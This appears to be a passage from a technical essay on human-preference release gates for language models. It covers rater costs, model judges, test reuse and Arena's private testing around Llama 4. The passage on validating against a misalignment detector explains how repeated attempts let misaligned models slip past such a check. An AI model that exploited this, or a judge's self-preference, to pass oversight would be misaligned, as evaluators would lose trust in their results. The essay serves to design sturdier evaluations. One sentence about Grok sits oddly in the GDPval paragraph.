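Most of the cost of a release gate comes from the time people spend reading. A rater can score a paragraph in under a minute, but a specialist may need more than an hour to compare two pieces of professional work.

### How long raters take

In the 2025 translation contest, raters marked and scored passages of roughly 100 words. Kocmi and colleagues report average times ranging from 23 seconds a passage for English into Ukrainian to 101 seconds for English into Italian. Each language pair had 6,500 to 8,700 ratings, which took 48 to 217 hours of work per pair.

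Agreement between raters also varied widely, and speed did not predict it. On passages that all of a language's raters had scored, correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.96. The three raters of Egyptian Arabic took 40 seconds a passage and agreed almost perfectly, while the 39 raters of Chinese took 96 seconds and had a correlation of only 0.23. Each language had its own raters and its own set of systems, so these figures don't prove that hurrying is harmless, but a developer can't judge the quality of ratings by how long they took.

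Professional work takes much longer to judge. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal memo, which take a professional seven hours on average. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without labels, although Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took over an hour on average. An expert judging a task for the first time needed 109 minutes, which would cost $86 at the median US wage for the occupation, or about $47 an hour. The actual cost is probably higher, because these experts had an average of 14 years' experience. OpenAI collected nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, so testing one model took about 2,000 hours.

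### A worked budget

The table assumes that an ordinary comparison takes three minutes, with nearly two spent reading two 200-word answers and a little over one on the prompt and the decision. It also assumes that ordinary raters earn $40 an hour and experts $100, though real rates vary a lot by country and skill. The sample sizes are the ones worked out earlier for a harm rule with 80% power.

| Test | Comparisons | Hours | Cost |
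|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary raters, to detect a true win rate of 45% | 617 | 31 | $1,234 |
| Ordinary raters, to detect a true win rate of 48% | 3,864 | 193 | $7,728 |
| Experts at an hour each, to detect a true win rate of 45% | 617 | 617 | $61,700 |

These are minimum costs. If raters call 30% of comparisons ties, and shared raters or prompts produce a design effect of 1.4, the developer may need about twice as many comparisons, which would raise the first figure to about $2,470. Recruitment adds to the cost. An hour of paid training for each of 20 raters costs $800, and specialists need more screening. OpenAI's experts had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz.

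Delay may matter more than wages. Twenty ordinary raters could finish the doubled test in about three hours each, with results ready the next day. Twenty experts would need 31 hours each for their test, which would take about six weeks at five hours a week. By then the developer will probably have a newer candidate.

The developer should weigh these costs against the cost of a wrong decision. Under the margin rule with a 5-point margin, a candidate equal to the baseline fails 46% of the time with 300 comparisons and 20% of the time with 615. At $2 a comparison, the larger test costs $630 more. For such a candidate, the extra spending is worthwhile if a false veto (failing the candidate wrongly) would cost more than about $2,400. A wasted training run or a month's delay will usually cost far more. With experts at $100 a comparison, the break-even point rises to about $121,000, and a small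 developer might reasonably choose the smaller test and accept its greater risk of a false veto.

### Using a judge to stretch the human votes

Automated scores can reduce the number of human votes without replacing them. In their 2026 work on translation contests, Gao and colleagues call this prediction-powered evaluation. They applied it to quality scores, but the arithmetic also works for votes, with a win counted as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0:

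1. The candidate and baseline answer several thousand prompts, and a model judge compares every pair of answers.
2. The developer picks a few hundred of those pairs at random, and people vote on them.
3. The developer calculates the judge's win rate for the candidate twice, once on the pairs people saw and once on the rest.
4. The difference between those two figures is used to adjust the people's result.

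The formula is:

estimate = people's win rate + λ × (judge's win rate on the other pairs − judge's win rate on the pairs people saw)

Suppose the candidate gets 46% of human votes on 463 pairs. It gets 54% of the judge's votes on those pairs and 55% on 5,000 others. With λ = 0.5, the estimate of its human vote share is 46 + 0.5 × (55 − 54), or 46.5%.

The judge in this example favours the candidate by about 8 points, but this bias affects both of the judge's win rates, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining 1-point difference suggests that the pairs people saw were slightly worse for the candidate than usual, and the formula corrects for part of that. The developer estimates λ from the pairs that have verdicts from both people and the judge. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to people's, λ will be close to zero and the estimate will be close to the people's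 result alone.

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the human and automated results across pairs of answers. For quality scores, this means the correlation between the differences in score, since the test compares two systems. If people judge L pairs and only the judge sees another U, then:

share of human labels saved = ρ² × U / (L + U)

When U is much larger than L, the last term is close to 1 and the saving is about ρ². A correlation of 0.5 therefore cuts the number of comparisons by 25%, from 617 to 463, while a correlation of 0.3 cuts it by only 9%, to 562. The saving is smaller when there are fewer extra automated verdicts. With a correlation of 0.5, the developer needs 476 human votes if there are 5,000 extra pairs, but 543 if there are only 500.

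Gao and colleagues also calculated 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two translation systems using only an automated judge, GEMBA, without the human correction. The intervals were very narrow, but they contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With the correction, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

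The method needs enough human votes to be reliable. In simulations with only 20, the standard version of the test gave a false positive up to 12% of the time instead of 5%. A permutation test, which compares the result with those from many random reversals of the same data, stayed close to 5%. The choice of test matters most for small subgroups, such as 30 Hindi prompts in a larger prompt set.

### Why the savings are usually small

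The savings measured so far are modest. Gao and colleagues tested 25 to 35 automated metrics on each of six datasets from the 2022 to 2024 translation contests. The average correlation for each dataset was between 0.17 and 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 saves only about 6%. The best metric saved 15.5% on English into German and 13.5% on English into Russian. Today's model judges may do better, since many of these metrics are old.

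One reason for the low figures is that a metric can identify a bad translation well and still compare two translations poorly. On translations from Czech into Ukrainian, the average correlation was 0.43 for the scores of individual systems but 0.25 for the difference between two systems. A hard passage tends to lower both systems' scores, which helps a metric match human scores but does not show which system is better.

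*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) found similarly small savings with an earlier form of the method, which reduced the number of human judgments by 7% to 13% on summaries and answers to questions. The paper also proved that, under its assumptions, no other unbiased method using the same metric could reliably do better.

Their analysis shows that disagreement between raters also limits the saving. Let γ be the variance between people judging the same output, divided by the variance in average quality between outputs. Even a metric that perfectly predicted the average human judgment could save at most 1/(1 + γ) of the labels. For the overall quality of summaries, γ was 1.00, so the limit was half. When raters corrected summaries instead of scoring them, γ fell to 0.36. But each correction cost $0.40, compared with $0.15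 for a score, and how much editing a text needs is a different measure from how much people like it.

For preference votes, a developer can estimate the saving from how often the judge agrees with voters. If each model wins about half the time and there are no ties, the correlation between the judge and a voter is twice their agreement rate minus one. A judge that agrees with voters 75% of the time therefore has a correlation of 0.5 and saves 25%. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, which implies a saving of roughly 10%.

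Under the same conditions, the most any judge could save is twice the rate at which two people agree, minus one. GDPval's experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, so the limit is about 42%. For the closely matched stories described earlier, where two readers agreed only 51.9% of the time, it is about 4%. The method therefore helps least when two models are so close that people can hardly agree on which is better, and a release gate often has to compare such models.

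A 25% saving may not be worth the trouble in an ordinary gate, where avoiding 154 comparisons saves $308. The judge's verdicts also cost money. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that translating the contest's main test set, several million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), cost about $32 with GPT-4.1 and $251 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasoned before translating. Judging 5,000 pairs of 200-word answers would involve a similar amount of text. The method is much more attractive for specialist work, because when experts cost $100 a comparison, the same 25% saves $15,400.

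#### Measuring the correlation for each candidate

The correlation between the judge's scores and human preferences depends on which two models are being compared, so the developer can't assume that last month's figure still holds. Chaganty and colleagues found that it varied considerably between systems. It may fall sharply if the developer has trained the new candidate on the judge's scores.

Suppose the developer expects a correlation of 0.5 and collects 463 votes, but the correlation is actually 0.3. The estimate remains unbiased, but the votes give only as much precision as about 509 ordinary comparisons, and the chance of detecting a candidate with a true win rate of 45% drops from 80% to about 73%. Someone outside the release team could calculate the correlation partway through, without revealing which model is ahead, and ask for more votes if it is low.

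Reusing the correction itself would be a worse mistake. Suppose the judge scored the last candidate 8 points too high, and a developer subtracts 8 from the next candidate's score instead of collecting human votes. The next candidate may have been trained further towards answers the judge scores highly, so the bias could have grown to 12 points. Only new human votes on the new candidate's answers would show this.

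### Other ways to spend less

The simplest way to save money is to test fewer candidates. Ten tests of 617 comparisons cost $12,340, while one costs $1,234, which is another reason to use automated scores to choose a single finalist. The 2025 translation contest saved in a similar way, using metrics to select only about 18 systems in each language pair for human rating, with eight places reserved for smaller open systems. The drawback is that automated scores may discard the candidate people would have liked best, and the developer may never find out. Users are still protected because human raters can reject a bad finalist.

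Leaving out prompts on which the models give nearly the same answer also saves money. The contest's organisers had people rate only the half of the source texts whose translations differed most, measured by how many short character sequences they shared. Suppose a candidate wins 45% of comparisons on the half of the prompts where its answers differ clearly from the baseline's, and raters choose at random on the rest. Its overall win rate is 47.5%, which takes about 2,470 comparisons to detect, while testing only the first half takes 617.

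The developer has to convert such a result to an overall figure, since 45% on half the prompts means 47.5% overall if the other half count as 50%, and has to adjust any margin in the same way. The measure of difference also matters, because a count of shared characters would rate two wordings of the same advice as very different but could miss a dropped "not" that reverses the meaning. Including some of the similar pairs would be a sensible check.

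Showing answers together also saves time. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored English-to-Japanese translations one at a time or in groups of two, three or four. The average time per passage fell from 77.8 seconds for one at a time to 55.4 for pairs and 53.7 for threes, then rose to 59.3 for fours. With three on the screen, the average gap between two raters' scores also fell, from 20 points out of 100 to 17. A preference gate already shows two answers together, so it gets most of this benefit. A developer with two finalists could show both beside the baseline, though Zouhar and colleagues found that a strong translation slightly lowered the scores of others on the same screen. If the developer then releases whichever finalist did better, its result will be biased upward by luck.

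Stopping early helps mainly when the candidate is very bad. After 309 comparisons, a candidate with a true win rate of 35% will typically be more than five standard errors below 50%, and stopping then saves about $616. The developer has to plan these early checks in advance and use stricter thresholds, as explained earlier. Chaganty and colleagues suggest another rule, which is to stop once the confidence interval is narrow enough. Near 50%, the interval's width hardly depends on which model is winning, so a team using this rule has little chance to stop just when its candidate is ahead by luck. The rule saves votes when the judge is more useful than expected.

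### Whether a judge could do most of the work

The case for relying mainly on model judges is strongest for long professional tasks. Many developers can't run a test that costs $61,700 and takes six weeks, but a judge could give them some evidence about every checkpoint. OpenAI's grader agreed with experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. A judge can also compare thousands of pairs, enough to detect small differences if its errors don't favour either model.

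Some of a judge's errors can be corrected. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that a judge's score depends on how much people would like an answer and on features such as its length or tone:

judge's score = β × human preference + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × tone + …

(The γs here are weights, unrelated to the γ for rater disagreement.) Maia Polo and colleagues use a small set of human ratings to estimate how much each feature sways the judge, then remove its effect. This improved predictions of human ratings for six judges on two collections of answers. They point out that the aim should be to match people, not to remove every preference. If people also like longer answers, removing the judge's whole preference for length would make it less accurate.

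This kind of correction assumes that its formula holds for the new candidate. If training has produced a habit that the formula leaves out, such as ending every answer with an offer of more help, the corrected judge may still reward it. Prediction-powered evaluation doesn't require knowing what the judge gets wrong, because people vote on a random sample of the candidate's own answers.

Even a high agreement rate may not be enough. OpenAI's GPT-5-based grader agreed with experts less often on the work of OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own answers. In a release gate, the baseline and the candidate usually come from the same developer, so some of that favouritism may cancel out, but the developer can't know how much without asking people. The grader also could not reliably handle 12 of the 220 tasks, and OpenAI still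 recommends human experts.

Researchers have nevertheless begun to use model judges instead of experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value AI produces per unit of energy, uses them to compare AI and human work on GDPval tasks. Three judges agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time, slightly more often than GDPval's experts did, though judges can also agree because they share a bias.

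For ordinary answers, cost is a weak argument for skipping human tests. A test that can detect a true win rate of 45% costs one or two thousand dollars, even after allowing for ties and correlated votes, and can be finished in a day or two. For expert work, a developer who can afford only 100 comparisons, or about $10,000, could combine them with a judge's verdicts on a much larger set. If the judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.5 with the experts', the combined result would be about as precise as 133 expert comparisons alone. That is still too few to detect a true win rate of 40% with 80% power, so the gate would reliably stop only candidates that are much worse than the baseline.

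## What happens when the gate is used again and again

A developer who updates a model every month will run the gate twelve times a year, and a pass in the twelfth round may mean less than a pass in the first. The developer may have kept submitting candidates until one passed by chance, or read the raters' reasons and trained the model to avoid those complaints. The developer may also have added the raters' choices to the training data, so that the gate now tests only what the model has already learned.

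### Trying until something passes

With 617 comparisons, the harm rule stops a candidate with a true win rate of 45% about 80% of the time. If a team submits five such candidates in turn, the gate stops all of them with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so at least one passes with probability 67%. The same arithmetic applies if the team submits one candidate five times with new votes, or makes a trivial change before each attempt. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team that believes in its model will tend to blame a failure on bad luck and try again.

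To bring the overall risk back to 20%, each test would have to stop a bad candidate 95.6% of the time, which takes 1,120 comparisons. An alternative that can take fewer comparisons is to retest every candidate that passes, using 617 comparisons with new prompts and new votes. A bad candidate gets through both tests 4% of the time, and at least one of five bad candidates gets through 18% of the time. But a candidate equal to the baseline now passes only 90% of the time, down from 95%.

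Repeated attempts also weaken the case for using a test to reject models instead of training on it. In the earlier example from *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a bad model has a 10% chance of passing, and half of the models that pass are good. Suppose the developer makes a small change to each failed model and tries again, up to five times, and the result of each attempt is independent of the others. Nearly all the good models pass, but so do 41% of the bad ones, and only 21% of the models that pass are good. With 20 attempts, only 11% of them are good, which is hardly better than with no test. MacDermott, who wrote the post, concedes that real developers don't try ideas at random. They use earlier scores to choose what to try next, and usually aim for the highest score instead of stopping at a threshold. MacDermott still expects much less overfitting than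 from training on the test, which is reasonable if there are few attempts.

Choosing the best of many checkpoints by their votes rewards luck, as the earlier example of ten candidates showed, and the error grows with the number of checkpoints. If 20 checkpoints all equal the baseline and each gets 400 comparisons, the highest result will lie on average 1.87 standard errors (of 2.5 points each) above 50%:

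50% + 1.87 × 2.5 points = 54.7%

Under the improvement rule, a single equal candidate has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 64%. Retesting the winner on 400 new comparisons corrects this: its average result is 50%, and its chance of passing returns to 5%. At $2 a comparison, the new test adds $800 to the $16,000 spent on the first 20. The developer must use only the new votes, because averaging the two results would still give about 52.3%.

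Selection is more useful when the checkpoints really differ. If their true win rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner's measured win rate averages about 56% and its true win rate about 52.3%. The developer has found a better model, but the true improvement is less than half the measured one.

### Fixing what the raters complain about

Raters' reasons are valuable because a developer can use them to decide what to change. Suppose several raters write that a candidate's answers have too many headings. The developer penalises headings, and the model learns to give the same three options as three paragraphs, each beginning "You could". The next panel sees no headings, and the candidate passes. It has improved if people disliked the headings themselves, but not by much if they disliked getting several options when they had asked for one answer. In that case, raters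 may take another round or two to put the new complaint into words.

The gate can also become less informative without any change in the raters. Suppose a model has ten faults and the raters can notice six of them. After a few rounds of comments and repairs, the developer has fixed those six. The model is better, but these raters can't notice the four faults that remain, so passing the gate again is weak evidence that the model is sound.

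### Training on the votes

Adding the raters' choices to the training data teaches the model their tastes directly, much as user feedback did in GPT-4o's training. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured a related effect in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data from Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called Arena. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with the same training budget but different shares of Arena data. They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

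| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues take the lack of improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as a sign that the gains don't carry over to other tasks. That conclusion seems too strong, since a model can become a much better assistant without learning more facts. Arena objects in *Our response* that a model judge (GPT-4o), not people, decided the ArenaHard comparisons. The experiment is good evidence that data from a test's own source raises scores on that test, but it can't show how much of the rise people would notice.

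New prompts from the same source may also repeat earlier ones. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received from Arena in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. A developer that runs its own models can record the prompts they receive, so submitting more candidates reveals more prompts. Cohere collected 5.9% of the site's prompts with one variant in the test and 19.4% with three. In a private gate, someone outside the training team should therefore run the candidate and keep the records.

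### What a score gives away

Theorists have studied test reuse mainly in contests with fixed answers. Suppose a contest has 400 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant who knows nothing submits 100 sets of random answers. By luck, some sets score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The contestant reverses every set that scored below 50%, so each set is now right about 52% of the time, and then takes the majority answer to each question. These majority answers are right about 65% of the time on the contest's questions, but would be right only half the time on new ones.

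A preference gate is less vulnerable to this trick because each candidate model generates new answers, which need new votes. But the prompts and the raters may stay the same. If the prompts include too many wedding toasts, a developer who sees precise scores can keep every small change that improves toasts, and the win rate will rise faster at the gate than among users.

#### The reusable holdout

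*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork and colleagues, 2015) presents a method called Thresholdout, which lets an analyst consult one held-out set many times. For each question, such as how accurate a model is, the program calculates the answer on both the training set and the held-out set:

1. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training-set answer. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
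2. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
3. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the comparison with the threshold. The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that changing any one record in the held-out set changes the probability of any sequence of answers by a factor of at most e^ε. For Thresholdout:

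ε = 2B / (σn)

Here B is the budget, σ is the scale of the noise and n is the number of held-out records. If the answers barely depend on any single record, the analyst can't use them to fit a model to chance patterns in the held-out set.

In a gate, votes from a development panel could serve as the training set and the gate's own votes as the held-out set. Suppose the gate has 617 votes and the noise scale is 0.02, or 2 percentage points. One disclosure gives an ε of 0.16, so a single vote can change the probability of an answer by at most about 18%. With a budget of six disclosures, ε is 0.97 and a single vote could change the probability by a factor of up to 2.6, which is a weak guarantee. The noise also makes the votes less informative. Its standard deviation is 2.8 points, more than the vote's own standard error, so the 617 votes are about as informative as 207 votes without noise.

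Thresholdout is therefore better suited to sets of tens of thousands of records. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set. This limit is high for a large data set, but a panel of a few hundred votes gets little benefit. The idea of a budget is still useful, because the budget shrinks only when the held-out set reveals a real disagreement.

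#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simpler method for prediction contests such as those on the website Kaggle. The leaderboard changes only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and the new score is rounded to the nearest multiple of that margin. Suppose a gate worked this way with a margin of 3 points, and a team's best result so far was 51%. A candidate that won 53% of its comparisons would leave the displayed score at 51%, while one that won 55% would raise it to 54%.

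This stops the contestant who submits random answers, because nearly all of the 100 sets leave the display unchanged and the contestant can't tell which ones scored better. Blum and Hardt proved guarantees for the Ladder even when each submission depends on all the earlier feedback. They also found that it withstood practical attacks and remained useful on real submissions from a Kaggle contest.

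The protection is weaker if one team can enter under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples needed to keep the error within ε grows roughly as:

M / ε³

M is the number of accounts, and ε is the size of the error, not the privacy measure above. A test with ten accounts needs about ten times as many examples as a test with one. Halving the error takes eight times as many examples, compared with four times for a test used once. Several product groups that share one gate and tell each other their results are in much the same position as a contestant with several accounts.

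#### Pass or fail

A gate reveals even less if it returns only pass or fail. Suppose a team tests up to five candidates, chooses each one using only the earlier verdicts, and stops at the first pass. It tests a later candidate only if all the earlier ones failed, so it could list all five before the first test. If all five are 5 points worse than the baseline, each has at most a 5% chance of passing under the margin rule, so the chance that any of them passes is at most 25%, even if the team reuses the same prompts and raters.

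If the team instead sees the exact number of wins out of 400, there are 401 possible results after one test and about 26 billion possible combinations after four. Each combination could lead to a different fifth candidate. The 25% bound no longer holds, because the team can choose a candidate that suits the peculiarities of this test.

Hiding the score and reporting only pass or fail doesn't help if the team keeps testing after a pass. The contestant with random answers only needed to know whether each set had scored above or below 50%. The team learns least from a verdict when the pass mark is far from the typical result, because most candidates then get the same verdict.

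### Benchmarks that survived heavy reuse

In practice, heavy reuse has done less damage than this theory might suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two sets of labelled pictures on which researchers had compared models for years, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Models that had gained more on the old images also gained more on the new ones, the opposite of what one would expect if researchers had merely been fitting the old test. They concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

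*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than 100 Kaggle contests. Contestants could submit repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the test data, while another part, used only once, decided the final ranking. Scores on the two parts were generally close, and the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

These results make it unlikely that a dozen honest rounds a year would make a gate unreliable through luck alone. But they come from tests in which luck affects scores much less. ImageNet's 50,000 test images give a standard error of about 0.2 points for a model that is 75% accurate, compared with 2.5 points for a win rate from 400 comparisons. Whether a picture shows a dog also doesn't depend on who labels it, but a panel of raters can share a taste for confident answers. If the developer trains the model to suit that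 taste, its win rate will also rise on new prompts judged by the same people.

### Private tests on Arena

Arena has the best public evidence on repeated testing with human votes. It lets developers enter unreleased models under anonymous names, collects votes and gives them the results privately. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before the release of Llama 4. They found 16 more on the leaderboard for image understanding. Google had 10 private variants on the main leaderboard between January and March, and smaller companies had few or none. Developers could release the best variant and leave the other scores unpublished. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they disclose this.)

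To show the effect of selecting the best score, Cohere entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the gap is ordinary noise because the scores' uncertainty intervals overlap. Arena is right, since the gap is only about one standard error, but a developer who publishes the higher score still gains 17 points without improving the model. That is equivalent to raising its win rate from 50% to 52.4%. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so part of it probably reflected a real difference between the versions.

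The size of the advantage with many variants is less clear. Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. That would raise the measured win rate of a model from 50% to 51.6%. Arena's estimate seems more plausible if the variants are equally good, since chance has little effect on a score based on 3,000 votes. In a gate with 400 votes per candidate, picking the best of 50 equal candidates would add about 5.6 percentage points to the measured win rate.

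Arena also argues that private tests help developers find their best models. It says that "any non-trivial boost" in a score must come from real improvement. Selection finds better models when the variants differ, but developers still need new votes to measure how good the chosen model is.

#### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick and reported that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Arena, which placed it second. It fell to fifth when Arena adjusted the scores for length and formatting. The standard, downloadable version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder cautions that score differences between models are often small, so the drop in rank looks larger than the drop in quality.

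Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

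Arena's voters judged an experimental version that differed from the model Meta released, although the votes were real and nothing suggests that Arena miscounted them. A developer can accidentally release a different model from the one it tested, for example by shortening the system prompt or compressing the model after it has passed the gate.

#### What Arena changed

Since 18 September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as preliminary if the model was tested anonymously before release, and removes the mark after enough new votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. This is effectively a fresh confirming test, but its value depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. If they stay in the average, 3,000 new votes only halve a bias that came from the first 3,000, while dropping the old votes removes the bias at once. Arena's policy doesn't specify whether it drops them. It can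 do so, and in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from that month.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer who wants a score published at an early release on the site must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

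Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private result and to limit each developer to, for example, three variants at once. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows multiple private variants, limited only by the system's capacity. Developers can also withdraw an unreleased model before voting ends, though nobody can stop the test of a released one. So the public can now see which scores are provisional, but not how many attempts came before them.

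Arena also shares conversations from these private tests with developers to help them improve their models. The Decoder reported that Arena defended this as "a positive thing" if the data helps models suit millions of people. This is defensible for a public service that both ranks models and helps companies build them, but a release gate that shared its test conversations with developers would gradually become part of training.

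Arena's *AutoEval scores* describes a reward model, trained on millions of Arena votes, that developers can use to shortlist models before a live test. Arena trained it on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on more than 40 models released later. When two models' true scores were more than 10 points apart, equivalent to a win rate of about 51.4%, it picked the better one more than 90% of the time. That is good enough to choose a finalist, but developers had presumably not trained those models against AutoEval. If they start to, its accuracy could fall, and live votes will be needed to detect the drop.

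### Safeguards and what they cost

Each safeguard takes some information away from the people improving the model, so a developer should also run a development panel. Its raters can explain their choices, see the same prompts twice and supply training data. At $2 each, 300 comparisons cost $600. The team can then learn what people want from the panel, even if it gets very little information from the gate.

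A developer could limit the number of attempts, for example by allowing three candidates for each planned release and dividing the permitted error among them. Under the margin rule, a 5% risk of a false pass becomes 1.67% for each attempt. To give an equal candidate an 80% chance of passing, each test then needs about 880 comparisons instead of 615, which adds $530. The limit will sometimes make a good fourth candidate wait for the next release. It also makes teams cautious about what they submit, so they may choose a small, safe change over an unusual one that people might have liked much more.

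The team should log every attempt, including candidates it withdrew before the votes were complete, because withdrawing a losing candidate can hide a failure. The log should also record the version tested, the system prompt, the rule and who saw the result. Managers can then put more trust in a pass on the first attempt than in one that followed four failures. Logging costs almost nothing and loses almost no information, but it can make people reluctant to try risky ideas if managers treat each failure as a mark against the team.

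One safeguard is to tell the training team only whether the candidate passed, while someone outside the team keeps the scores and the raters' reasons. Of all the safeguards, this one most limits what the team can learn. A team whose candidate fails doesn't know whether people disliked the tone or the length of its answers, and may work for weeks on the wrong problem. The team can ask the development panel, but that panel may not have noticed the fault. A reasonable compromise is to release the reasons after the developer has retired the prompts, perhaps two rounds later. The team should be told about a dangerous error, such as a wrong dose in medical advice, at once, even if that weakens the test.

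**The developer can renew the prompts.** If writing a realistic prompt takes five minutes at $40 an hour, 617 new ones cost about $2,060, more than the votes on them. Recent requests from users who have agreed to their use are cheaper, but the developer needs to remove any that duplicate training data. New prompts make progress harder to track, since a candidate may do better only because the requests suited it. Keeping a small set of old pairs, as already suggested for checking changes in raters' taste, preserves some continuity.

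**A second panel can check the main gate.** Its raters judge only candidates that have already passed, on prompts the training team has never seen. They can stop a candidate that passed by luck and show whether models are being tuned to pass the main gate. Suppose that over four releases the main panel gives candidates an average of 53% and the second panel gives the same candidates 48%. With 617 comparisons per panel in each release, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points for one release and 1.4 points for the average of four, so the 5-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance. Some gap is normal because only candidates that did well with the main panel reach the second, but this effect is small if most candidates pass easily.

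The second panel's votes cost $1,234 a release, and the developer can't use them to improve the model. The team also learns something about the panel's preferences from each verdict. If the team keeps adjusting candidates until the second panel approves, that panel becomes another gate with the same weaknesses. A developer who releases every month could save the second panel for the two or three largest updates of the year and recruit new raters after a candidate fails.
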